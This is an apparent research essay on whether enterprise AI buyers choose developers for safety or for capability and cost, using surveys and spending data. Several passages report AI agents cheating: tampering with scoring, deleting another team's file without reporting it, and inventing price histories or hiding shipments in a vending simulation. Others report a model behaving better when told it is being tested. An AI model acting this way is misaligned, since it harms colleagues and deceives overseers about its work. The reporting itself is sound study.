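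VentureBeat's evidence that predictability explains Anthropic's lead is thin. It includes no measurements of how much each developer's models change between versions. It relies mainly on Simon Smith, an executive at the health marketing company Klick Health, who found GPT-5.2 "more mechanical than its predecessor" and kept turning to Claude for business writing. His complaint was about style, and he also thought OpenAI's models were probably the most intelligent available for research and planning. Anthropic's updates also did not remain as welcome as VentureBeat suggests. Mowshowitz notes that people disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

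In all these cases the buyer wants something for itself, such as fewer errors, better documents or a stable product. Restraint over catastrophic risks could win customers more directly if they treat it as a sign that a developer is generally careful. Suppose a law firm cannot tell which developers handle confidential files properly and believes that half of them do. Suppose also that 60% of the careful developers would publicly hold back a risky model, but only 20% of the careless ones would. Out of 100 developers, 30 careful and 10 careless ones would then hold a model back, so if the law firm sees a developer do this, it can raise its estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to 75%.

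A broken pledge would lower the same estimate. But restraint works as a signal only while it is harder for careless developers than for careful ones. If holding back a model became a reliable way to win business, careless developers would do it as often as careful ones, and the law firm would learn nothing from it.

Few buyers have said publicly that they reason this way. Gunjan Patel, a director of engineering at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, comes closest. Patel told VentureBeat that Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more" than other developers and discussed security implications in every meeting. Palo Alto Networks gave Claude to 2,500 developers. But Patel was describing how Anthropic treated a customer, not whether it had held back a model or kept a pledge. Palo Alto Networks also found that it built new features 20 to 30% faster with Claude, which might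 have been reason enough to buy it.

In *Understanding Anthropic*, the finance writer Hobart (2026) doubts that developers' reputations are stable enough to carry such a signal. Hobart argues that a developer's brand tends to follow either its best model or whichever adequate model is cheapest, so public perception fluctuates. Hobart also describes Anthropic's typical early customers as start-ups and software engineers at the companies keenest on AI. If a reputation for caution had been Anthropic's main attraction, one would expect banks and hospitals to have been the first to buy. But they may adopt every new technology later, and Johnston's account suggests that some of them did prefer Claude once they were ready to buy.

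Kahn's article is the most detailed case for safety as a selling point, but he writes that Claude has won business customers largely because it performs better at tasks they care about, above all coding.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 that a perceived safety lapse could do disproportionate harm to its revenue, because business customers have heightened expectations of safety. It also said it could lose customers if it lost its safety-focused image.

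If this is right, part of Anthropic's income is a premium it could lose if customers believed it had lapsed on safety. But customers might also leave over a harmless incident that looked bad, which would make the premium less effective at rewarding honesty.

But companies list risk factors as a legal precaution, not to measure how likely each risk is. A company that omits a risk may face shareholder lawsuits if the risk comes true, but it loses little by listing an unlikely one, so lawyers list almost everything. Nolan puts Anthropic's risk factors at about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page filing, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, puts them at 69,800 words. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, calls such documents mostly repetitious boilerplate, though with some parts that matter.

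Anthropic also worded the warning conditionally, with the phrase "to the extent". The company told investors what would follow if customers lost confidence, but did not estimate how likely that was or how much less customers would spend.

Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the court cases end. So it has warned that it could lose customers by seeming careless or by showing restraint, but it hasn't said which loss would be larger.

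### What buyers say in surveys

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, published the survey result most favourable to the safety argument. In 2024, it reported that organisations' most common reason for moving to a new language model was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). Simon Willison quotes the passage in full on his blog (Willison, 2024).

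The ranking is somewhat uncertain. The percentages add up to 173%, so respondents could give several reasons, and the top two reasons are only two points apart. Even in a random sample of 600 organisations, each figure would have a margin of error of about four points.

The order also depends on how Menlo grouped the answers. It combined security with safety but separated performance from expanded capabilities, although both describe what a model can do. Between 42% and 83% of respondents chose performance, expanded capabilities or both, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. Unless the overlap was almost complete, capability as a whole was a more common reason than security and safety, which 46% chose. If Menlo had split security from safety, neither could have scored above 46%.

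In the same passage, Menlo says that Anthropic gained that year as some companies switched from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the new Claude model became the best available. It does not credit safety with those gains. The percentages cover organisations moving to any new model, so they cannot show why customers chose Anthropic.

Later surveys separate the meanings of safety a little better, and they mostly show concern about data. Kong (2025), which sells software for managing connections between programs, commissioned a survey in which 31% of respondents named security and data privacy compliance as their top factor in choosing a model provider. Kong's question is more demanding than Menlo's because it asks for the most important factor, but the answer concerns data security rather than restraint.

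*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz of chief information officers at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies. According to The Decoder, more than a third preferred proprietary models to open-weight ones, citing faster improvement, a shortage of skilled staff and data security. Trust in the leading developers had grown considerably over two years. But it had grown for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a preference for proprietary models helps every company that sells them, including the less careful ones.

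Other survey answers suggest that cost matters. Dataiku, which sells software for building AI systems, reports that 55% of chief information officers had switched models at least once, mainly to save money. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 23% of companies named the price per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% a month earlier. That question was about the computing platforms on which companies run AI, so it is weak evidence of how they choose a model's developer. Such a fast increase may also reflect a change in who answered.

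Even a perfectly worded survey would record what buyers say, which may differ from what they do. Managers have a reason to tell a researcher that security came first, since no board would criticise that answer. Even a sincere answer may not explain the purchase. Airline passengers would probably rank safety above price, yet most choose a flight by price and timetable because they assume that every airline is safe enough. Similarly, a hospital may insist on encrypted records, find that three developers provide them, and buy from the cheapest.

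Buyers' stated reasons can also understate how much safety affects which developer gets the sale. An engineer who picks the best coding model from an approved list will say that performance decided the choice, and may not know that the legal department had already excluded a developer it considered reckless.

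## The case that buyers choose on capability and cost

The rival view is that companies buy whichever model does a job best for the money, and a developer's safety reputation seldom changes the decision. A buyer can try several models on its own work, compare results and costs, and use the best one for its next project.

### How companies pick a model

Wang, Xu and colleagues surveyed 100 chief information officers for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, 2025). Companies increasingly started with public rankings such as LM Arena, where people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The companies then ran their own trials. One buyer said, "It's hard to pick without really trialing things." A developer's reputation cannot help its model in a blind vote, and it shouldn't help much in a trial on the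 buyer's own documents or code.

In the survey, 37% of respondents used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Some wanted to avoid depending on one supplier, but the main reason was that different models were good at different things. Technology companies typically picked Anthropic for coding. Within coding, some users preferred Claude for filling in detailed code and Google's Gemini for designing larger systems. For simple internal tasks, respondents often chose on cost alone. One executive said that all the models now did most tasks well enough, "so pricing has become a much more important factor".

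Some of the findings fit the safety view better. Interviewees strongly emphasized security, and both security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability when choosing a model. For their most visible applications, companies preferred leading models with well-known brands. But a brand can be strong for reasons other than safety. Many chief information officers bought the business version of ChatGPT because their employees already knew and loved it.

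Wang and colleagues also suggest that Anthropic's reputation came partly from its capability. Software companies and start-ups adopted Claude first because it was good at coding, and their spending then gave Anthropic "the scale and reputation valued by more traditional large enterprises". If so, a bank's stated trust in Anthropic may come partly from years of good coding models, and crediting that trust entirely to safety work would overstate what the safety work contributed.

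Andreessen Horowitz repeated the survey for January 2026 among executives at very large companies. It found that 81% used model families from three or more developers, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Wang and colleagues use the phrase "R&D is customer acquisition" to sum up how Anthropic gained customers. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where executives consistently said that rapid gains in capability had persuaded them to adopt its models. When buying finished applications, 65% preferred established suppliers where they had the choice, partly because they trusted them, but also because the products worked with their existing systems and were simpler to purchase. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, and it did not choose the respondents at random.

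Most of AI developers' revenue comes from buyers with good reason to test models carefully. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) analysed what American businesses pay for AI through Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. The top 1% of firms supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. These firms are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and they spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm.

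At those rates, a heavy user with 100 employees spends about $12 million a year, so a model that does the same work for 5% less would save it around $600,000, enough to pay for several weeks of engineers' time. A typical firm that size spends under $20,000 a year and would save less than $1,000, so it might sensibly rely on a developer's reputation instead. But the typical firm's choice has little effect on the developer's income.

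Menlo Ventures (2026) concluded in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that "for now, money follows capability", although it invests in Anthropic and could have credited the company's success to its safety reputation. It estimated that the leading laboratories' share of what businesses spend on using AI had risen from 50% to 69% in a year. But a market that rewarded safety could have produced the same result, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have better safety grades than open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral.

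Google and OpenAI both received a C in the July 2026 safety index, yet Menlo Ventures found that Google's share of business API spend fell from 21% to 9% while OpenAI's grew. Something other than the grade must explain the difference in sales. Google also lost share even though it was a familiar supplier, which the 2025 survey had listed among its advantages with large companies.

### Loyalty to a name

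Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Over 80% of it, or more than $13.6 billion, came from model versions released in the six months to September 2026. On the capability view, this means that Anthropic has to win its customers again with each release, and that customers' trust in 2024 would not have protected it if its 2026 models had been poor.

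Fast growth accounts for much of the figure, however. Nolan reports that revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, which puts first-quarter revenue at about $4.7 billion. Even if customers had kept spending that much on the older models, those models would have supplied only 28% of third-quarter revenue. They supplied less than 20%, or under $3.4 billion, so spending on them fell by more than a quarter in six months.

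Customers who replaced an old version of Claude with a new one still stayed with Anthropic, so they could be loyal to the company without being loyal to any one model. The 80% figure doesn't establish whether they compared Anthropic's new models with rival ones before upgrading. It does make inertia an unlikely explanation for most of the revenue, because customers were not simply leaving old systems running.

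Customer inertia seems to help OpenAI more than Anthropic. In the January 2026 survey, 75% of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its most advanced models, in working systems. Only 46% of OpenAI's customers were using GPT-5.2, and many kept older models that "work well enough". Timing explains part of the gap, since GPT-5.2 was the newest of these models. But the pattern was similar in the 2025 survey, where 67% of OpenAI's customers were using models below its top tier, compared with 27% of Anthropic's.

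PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, argues that customers are less free to leave than this suggests. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks halves in six to 12 months, while switching costs persist. Companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into the systems they use to test and release software, and replacing a model does not undo that work. Executives in the 2025 survey also said switching was getting harder as they gave models longer tasks. One had pages of instructions written specifically for OpenAI's models.

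This is consistent with the capability view, which requires only that new work go to the best model. Frequent releases may even make it easier for customers to punish a careless developer. A customer who is already testing a new version can conveniently test a competitor's as well, and a recent safety lapse could be a reason to do so.

### If models become commodities

In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Thompson (2026) describes a future in which even capability earns developers little. A developer spends billions of dollars training a leading model, and competitors then "distil" it by training a cheaper model on its answers. Their open-weight models, mostly from China, become good enough for many buyers, and the original developer loses its lead before it has recovered its costs. Once buyers can exchange one model for another, models are commodities, and most of the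 profit goes to other companies. At present these are the makers of computing hardware, and eventually they will be whoever owns the product that people use directly. Thompson calls this the pessimistic case for the developers and thinks it legitimate.

A safety reputation could still win sales when buyers choose on capability and cost, because a buyer who finds two models equal on both gives up nothing by choosing the more careful developer. But competition would keep that developer's profit margin on the extra sales thin, so it would lose little by breaking a safety promise.

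Buyers still pay heavily for the leading developers' models. According to Menlo Ventures, open-weight models account for 19% of business use but only 4% of spending. Their share of use has risen from 11% a year earlier, however, which suggests that copies are already taking over some of the easier work.

### SpaceXAI's growth

SpaceXAI's growth is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that business buyers reward safety. It has the weakest safety reputation of the large American sellers, yet Kharazian found that 6.3% of Ramp's business customers paid it in October 2026, up 2.2 percentage points from September. Its customer base in Ramp's index grew by more than half in that month. The index covers more than 85,000 businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), so the increase represents roughly 1,900 firms. Kharazian compares SpaceXAI's rise to Anthropic's, attributes it to a good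 coding product and a popular agent, and says the company has an immense advantage in computing power.

SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 did badly in a test of whether AI agents cheat. The test is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results that the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

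Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. By this measure, the models differ greatly in reliability for business use, which is what a safer developer is supposed to sell.

The comparison does not prove that buyers knew about the cheating and didn't care, because Gray Swan published its results on 1 December, after the October payments. When they paid, buyers could have known about SpaceXAI's poor safety grades, but not about these figures. Ramp's data also don't show what the new customers used Grok for. Some may have wanted only summaries of news articles, a task that gives an agent few chances to delete a colleague's files.

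The number of customers is also a poor guide to how much they spend. Benaich notes that Ramp counts any payment during the month, so a $30 trial counts the same as a $1 million contract. A firm that started paying SpaceXAI may have kept paying Anthropic, whose customer count also rose in October. And SpaceXAI might have grown faster with a better safety reputation. Its 6.3% share remains far below those of Anthropic and OpenAI, each above 40%, but finding out whether safety has anything to do with the gap would require comparing equally capable models.

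Grok's capability had improved. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which each model ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Over six runs, Grok 4.7 finished with an average of $10,537, against $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. No Grok model had previously beaten the newest Claude Opus in this test. Andon Labs published the result in late September, just before SpaceXAI's strong month, and the capability view predicts that order. One benchmark can't establish the cause, but it makes SpaceXAI's growth despite a bad reputation less puzzling.

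Anthropic's model also looked worse in the vending test than Gray Swan's results might suggest. All three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid that it had received duplicate shipments. A buyer who saw only these results would have no obvious reason to think Claude was more honest than the others.

Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that this was a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. The cheating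 rates are also high because the situation was chosen for producing cheating. Still, some of Fable's advantage in published tests may disappear in ordinary use.

Even allowing for these doubts, SpaceXAI's poor safety reputation did not stop about 1,900 more firms from paying it. If those firms screen their suppliers, either SpaceXAI passed or the screening did not cover purchases of that size.

### When safety measures put buyers off

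A developer can also lose sales because of its safety measures. Anthropic estimates that Fable 5 passes questions on subjects such as hacking or biology to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions, but that figure is an average over all customers. If a tenth of customers work in the affected fields and everyone else never triggers the safeguard, that tenth could trigger it in almost half of their sessions. Those customers would have good reason to look for another developer's model.

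Delaying a release reduces sales more directly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but said it was too dangerous to release publicly, largely because of its skill at hacking. Two months later, it released Fable 5 with added safeguards. Thompson found that Fable made other leading models "feel small and dumb". If other buyers would have agreed, Anthropic spent two months withholding a product they would have preferred to anything on the market.

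Within a week of the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, though it said the method had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The shutdown was prompted by the government's order rather than by Anthropic's own safety policy, but for a company that had just built something on Fable, it had the same effect as an outage. Such a company has a practical reason to keep an account with a second developer, whatever it thinks of either developer's principles.

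The dispute over data retention is the clearest record of buyers resisting a safety measure. The 30-day storage rule that came with Fable 5 changed nothing for subscribers to Anthropic's consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations for safety purposes. The rule therefore affected the customers who had specifically arranged for privacy.

Anthropic tried to make the rule more acceptable to customers. Its employees could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to in writing. A small group of approved reviewers used software that prevented copying, and a log recorded each time they viewed a conversation. Customers who bought directly from Anthropic could turn storage on for one project and leave it off for the rest.

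Many buyers still could not use the models. If the account in *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) is right, Microsoft told its employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work, although it was reselling the model. Some companies are bound by rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports. Strict limits on Anthropic's reviewers did not help them, because only their own staff could review the material.

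Reuters reported on 20 August that Anthropic planned to let customers hold the stored data themselves, according to *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026). Popular AI warned that this would not restore the old arrangement, because a copy of the data would still exist.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced its compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers hold the records and receive any misuse warnings themselves. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, said the bank had helped shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them" (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). *Anthropic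 Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the change as a retreat after pushback from customers.

Anthropic does not charge for the system, and customers pay only their cloud provider's usual storage fees. These buyers cared a great deal about data security, but Anthropic earned no separate fee for providing it and had to do so before they would buy its best models at the normal price. The banks spent months working to make Fable usable when they could have given up on it. The most obvious reason is that the model was strong, though trust in Anthropic may have contributed.

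Customers changed who acts on Anthropic's monitoring, though they did not force the company to abandon it. A bank will want to respond to a warning that a thief is using its stolen login. But if the customer itself is misusing the model, the warning goes to the organisation responsible. The new system therefore protects careful customers well but gives the public less protection against customers who misuse the model.

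### Reliability as part of capability

Defenders of the safety view can reply that reliability is a kind of capability. Suppose a company tries two coding agents and rejects the one that deletes other teams' files. Its engineers will say they chose the agent that performed better, while the developer's safety researchers will say their work won the sale. Both can be right, and sales figures can't separate the two explanations. Capability and trust also overlap in the January 2026 survey, where some executives said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had sped up their adoption of AI partly because greater accuracy led to greater trust.

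This reply defends only part of the safety view. Sales won through reliability go to whichever developer makes the most reliable model. In Gray Swan's cheating test, that developer was OpenAI, although Anthropic has the higher safety grade. Buyers also reward honest behaviour only as far as their tests can detect dishonesty.

Suppose one model completes 900 of 1,000 trial tasks without cheating and reports the other 100 as failed. A second model appears to complete 950 but cheated on 100 of those, so it actually completed 850. If the buyer's checks catch 80 of the 100 cheats, the second model scores 870 and the buyer chooses the first. If the checks catch only 20, the second model scores 930 and the buyer chooses it instead.

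## Whether Anthropic's sales followed its reputation or its models

Anthropic has had a reputation for caution since its founding, while its market share has grown enormously but very unevenly. If customers buy because they trust Anthropic, its sales should change when its reputation does, but if they buy for capability, sales should change when Anthropic or a rival releases a better model.

### What the market-share figures measure

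Menlo Ventures estimates how businesses divide their API spending among developers. Its latest figures come from a September 2026 survey by the polling company Morning Consult of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Wang and colleagues asked 100 senior executives at very large companies about their spending and whose models they used in working systems. Wang and colleagues also included figures from Yipit, which tracks a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies.

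Ramp counts how many of the American businesses on its payment platform pay each developer, regardless of how much they spend. Its *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) reports these counts from a year before its latest figures. VentureBeat surveys organisations with at least 100 employees, and Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports which developer's platform they mainly use to coordinate AI agents.

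| Source | Date | Sample | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | 2023 | Business decision-makers | Share of the enterprise model market | 12% | 50% |
| Menlo Ventures | 2024 | Business decision-makers | Share of the enterprise model market | 24% | 34% |
| Menlo Ventures | Mid-2025 | Business decision-makers | Share of the enterprise model market | 32% | 25% |
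| Menlo Ventures | Late 2025 | Business decision-makers | Share of API spend | 40% | 27% |
| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | Nearly 400 US decision-makers | Share of API spend | 55% | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | 100 executives at very large companies | Share of model spending | Not given | About 56% |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | 100 executives at very large companies | Companies with its models in working systems | 44% | 78% |
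| Yipit | Around January 2026 | About 1,000 mid-sized and large companies | Companies using it | Near 55% | Around 85% |
| Ramp | October 2025 | US businesses on Ramp | Firms paying it | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| Kharazian | October 2026 | More than 85,000 US businesses on Ramp | Firms paying it | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Marshall | August 2026 | 162 organisations | Main platform for AI agents | 11% | 33% |

Estimates conflict most sharply on spending at the turn of 2026. Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%, while Wang and colleagues, whose study was published by Andreessen Horowitz, found that OpenAI received about 56%. Each firm had invested in the company it reported as the leader. Wang and colleagues disclose Andreessen Horowitz's stake in OpenAI and say they checked their results against outside data and public revenue estimates.

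The two investors also counted different things. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue and left out start-ups, including those that make AI coding tools. Coding uses many tokens and is Anthropic's strongest area. Menlo's recent figures cover only API payments, so they leave out seats in ChatGPT's business version, and OpenAI leads in general-purpose chatbots. These choices would make the two results differ even if neither investor favoured either developer.

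The sources give similar estimates of OpenAI's lead in customers. In January 2026, OpenAI had about 1.8 times as many customers as Anthropic in the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 1.8 times as many on Ramp and 1.5 times as many in Yipit's panel. Anthropic could have fewer customers than OpenAI and still receive more money because its customers spent more on average. For example, if nine firms each pay OpenAI $1,000 and one pays Anthropic $50,000, OpenAI has 90% of the customers but about 15% of the money.

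Ramp's records of token purchases support Menlo's latest estimate. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in July 2026, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models, and GPT-5.6 Sol for 23% of their spending on OpenAI's. Fable brought in about 75% as much as Sol, so 11.4% of Anthropic's sales equalled about 17% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's sales were therefore about one and a half times OpenAI's, or about 60% of the two developers' combined sales, compared with 64% in Menlo's September figures. Technology firms are overrepresented in this part of Ramp's data, which favours Anthropic, but the agreement between the two sources makes it less likely that Menlo's investment in Anthropic distorted its result.

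Ramp's customer counts miss large corporations that manage their spending through other companies, and they include many start-ups. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* found that in March 2026 Anthropic led OpenAI by 66% to 59% among firms with venture capital, but trailed it by 30.6% to 35.2% among all firms. A sample with fewer start-ups would probably have shown Anthropic further behind.

The series also has a break. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* put Anthropic at 34.4% and OpenAI at 32.3% for April 2026, the first time Anthropic had led. A month later, Yellow's *Anthropic Tops OpenAI In Business AI Spending Despite Trump Feud* reported Ramp's May figures as 41% for Anthropic, up 2.5 points, and 39.5% for OpenAI, essentially unchanged. Those changes imply April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and about 39.5% for OpenAI, which are well above the figures Ramp published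 for April and would put OpenAI ahead that month.

Ramp had probably recalculated the index with more firms. VentureBeat (2026) reported in May that the index covered more than 50,000 businesses, and the figure in Yellow's article is more than 70,000. The recalculation therefore accounts for about four of the 30 points that Anthropic gained between October 2025 and October 2026. Without it, OpenAI would have lost about two points instead of apparently gaining five.

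VentureBeat's survey is the least stable of these sources. Microsoft led in April and May, Anthropic in June and Microsoft again in July, as different people answered. Marshall also reports that the August sample leaned towards mid-sized companies outside technology. Anthropic's low figure still suggests that a lead in spending may not extend to every kind of customer. Seventeen of the 45 organisations that used Anthropic's agent platform made it their main one, compared with 52 of the 75 that used OpenAI's.

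### Sales and model releases

Menlo's figure for Anthropic doubled between 2023 and 2024, when some companies moved from GPT-4 to the newly released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's safety reputation did not change comparably that year. But annual figures cannot link a gain to a particular release, so Ramp's monthly counts are more useful. The counts below are as Ramp first published them. "About" marks a figure calculated from the change Ramp reported for that month or the next.

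| Month | Firms paying Anthropic | Change in points | Firms paying OpenAI | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | +2.1 | 35.8% | |
| November | About 15.1% | +0.8 | 34.8% | Claude Opus 4.5 released |
| December | 16.7% | About +1.6 | 36.8% | |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | +2.8 | 35.9% | |
| February | 24.4% | +4.9 | About 34% | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex released; Pentagon dispute peaks on the 27th |
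| March | 30.6% | +6.3 | 35.2% | First full month after the Pentagon's decision |
| April | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% | Claude outages and usage limits |
| May (recalculated) | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% | |
| June | About 42.4% | About +1.4 | About 39.5% | Fable 5 released, then suspended |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% | |
| September | About 43.7% | About −0.1 | About 40.6% | GPT-6 Astra overtakes Fable in spending |
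| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% | |

The steepest part of the rise began after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. Menlo Ventures considers it the first model that could carry out long tasks with little supervision. Traffic from AI agents on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models, tripled in the week after the launch. Just before the effect reached Ramp's data, Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* had described a stalled market and named a leap in technology as one of two things that could restart it. Anthropic's monthly gains then grew for four straight months.

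Few businesses were leaving OpenAI at this stage. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found in January that each developer lost about 4% of its customers a month and 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's new customers had kept their existing supplier and added Claude for certain teams or tasks. A company that had stopped trusting OpenAI would more likely have cancelled.

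A defender of the reputation view could answer that a steady reputation can also produce a rising share if customers are slow to reconsider. Suppose buyers had always preferred Anthropic by 60 to 40 but reconsidered only a fifth of their spending every six months. Starting from 12%, Anthropic's share would have reached 22% after six months, 29% after a year and 40% after two years, with no change in buyers' preferences. Menlo's figures up to late 2025 are similar.

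Companies buying AI for the first time have no old supplier to leave, so if a steady preference had caused Anthropic's rise, their choices would have been steady too, but theyshifted over time. *The Great AI Switching*, an individual's dashboard of Ramp's card data, puts Anthropic's share of first-time buyers at 13% in March 2024 and 65% in February 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 82% to 32%, with the first sharp drop in September 2025. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reports that these buyers' spending split 60 to 40 in OpenAI's favour in early December 2025 and was even by early January. By mid-March 2026, Anthropic received more than 73% of it. Opus 4.5 is the obvious candidate for what made Anthropic more attractive that winter.

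The timing of sales growth alone is weak evidence that better models caused it, because Anthropic releases models so often that almost any good month will come soon after a release. A harder test is how sales changed when Anthropic's new models disappointed people and its rival's impressed them.

### OpenAI's recovery and Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% (about $5.4 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 144% (about $6.8 billion) in the second. Marshall reports that in the week of 7 September, spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. The same month, GPT-6 Astra overtook Fable in Ramp's chart of spending by model.

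OpenAI's recovery shows far more in spending than in customer numbers. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, wrote in August that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers. Yet Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that Anthropic's lead in paying firms had widened slightly that month, to four points. Both can be true because customers can move much of their work from one developer to another while still paying both.

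OpenAI's recovery did not come at Anthropic's expense over the year as a whole. In Menlo's figures, Anthropic's share of API spend rose 15 points between late 2025 and September 2026 and OpenAI's rose four, while Google's fell 12 and the combined share of all other developers fell seven.

#### Model quality and price

Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's difficult period partly to unpopular Opus models and the strength of Astra, and says prediction markets already reflected it before the revenue figure came out. Kitson reports that Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, likewise linked OpenAI's growth to its latest products' appeal to developers.

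Ramp called Fable the best AI model ever released, but found that it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month. GPT-5.6 Sol, at half the price, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. In late August, Fortune (2026) reported that Fable still accounted for only 11% of companies' spending with Anthropic. Businesses did not choose the most capable model regardless of price, and Anthropic lost ground to a cheaper model that was good enough, even though it had the best model and the best safety grade.

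Falling prices held back every developer's revenue. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early September, partly because companies set cheaper models as the default for their staff. At the lower price, a developer has to sell 69% more tokens to earn the same revenue. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that people use AI less in summer. Both would have slowed Anthropic's growth even if its customers had stayed satisfied, but neither would explain why OpenAI did better.

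#### Data rules

Kharazian attributed Fable's weak sales to its cost and its data-storage requirements. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule was a safety measure, so if Kharazian is right, Anthropic's caution reduced Fable's sales.

The rule cannot explain most of the slowdown, though, because it applied only to Fable and Mythos. Suppose that without it Fable would have accounted for 23% of spending on Anthropic's models, as Sol did at OpenAI, and taken no sales from other Claude models. Third-quarter revenue would then have been about 15% higher and would have grown by 69% instead of 47%, still less than half of the previous quarter's rate. This also counts as the rule's effect everything that kept buyers away from Fable, including the price.

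If the rule had been the main obstacle, spending should have picked up after Anthropic relaxed it in September. Kharazian found that Ramp's customers spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens in October than in September, and 2.1% more on OpenAI's. But Ramp's data leave out many of the large regulated companies that had objected most, so some of them may have returned without appearing in the figures.

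#### Computing supply

A shortage of computing power limited Anthropic's sales earlier in the year. According to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, in February every Claude plan had usage limits and Anthropic was turning away revenue because it could not meet demand. By April users were also complaining of frequent outages and worse results. Ramp expected Anthropic's deal with SpaceX to solve the shortage for the immediate future.

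A shortage doesn't explain the third quarter, because supply was tightest while revenue was growing fastest. But the shortage may have made the second quarter look unusually good. If new capacity let Anthropic serve customers who had been waiting since the winter, part of the 144% came from clearing a backlog, which could happen only once.

#### The June suspension

According to Yellow, a June 2026 order barred non-Americans, including those who worked at Anthropic, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone rather than try to enforce the order. The US Department of Commerce later lifted the restrictions, and businesses were buying Fable in July.

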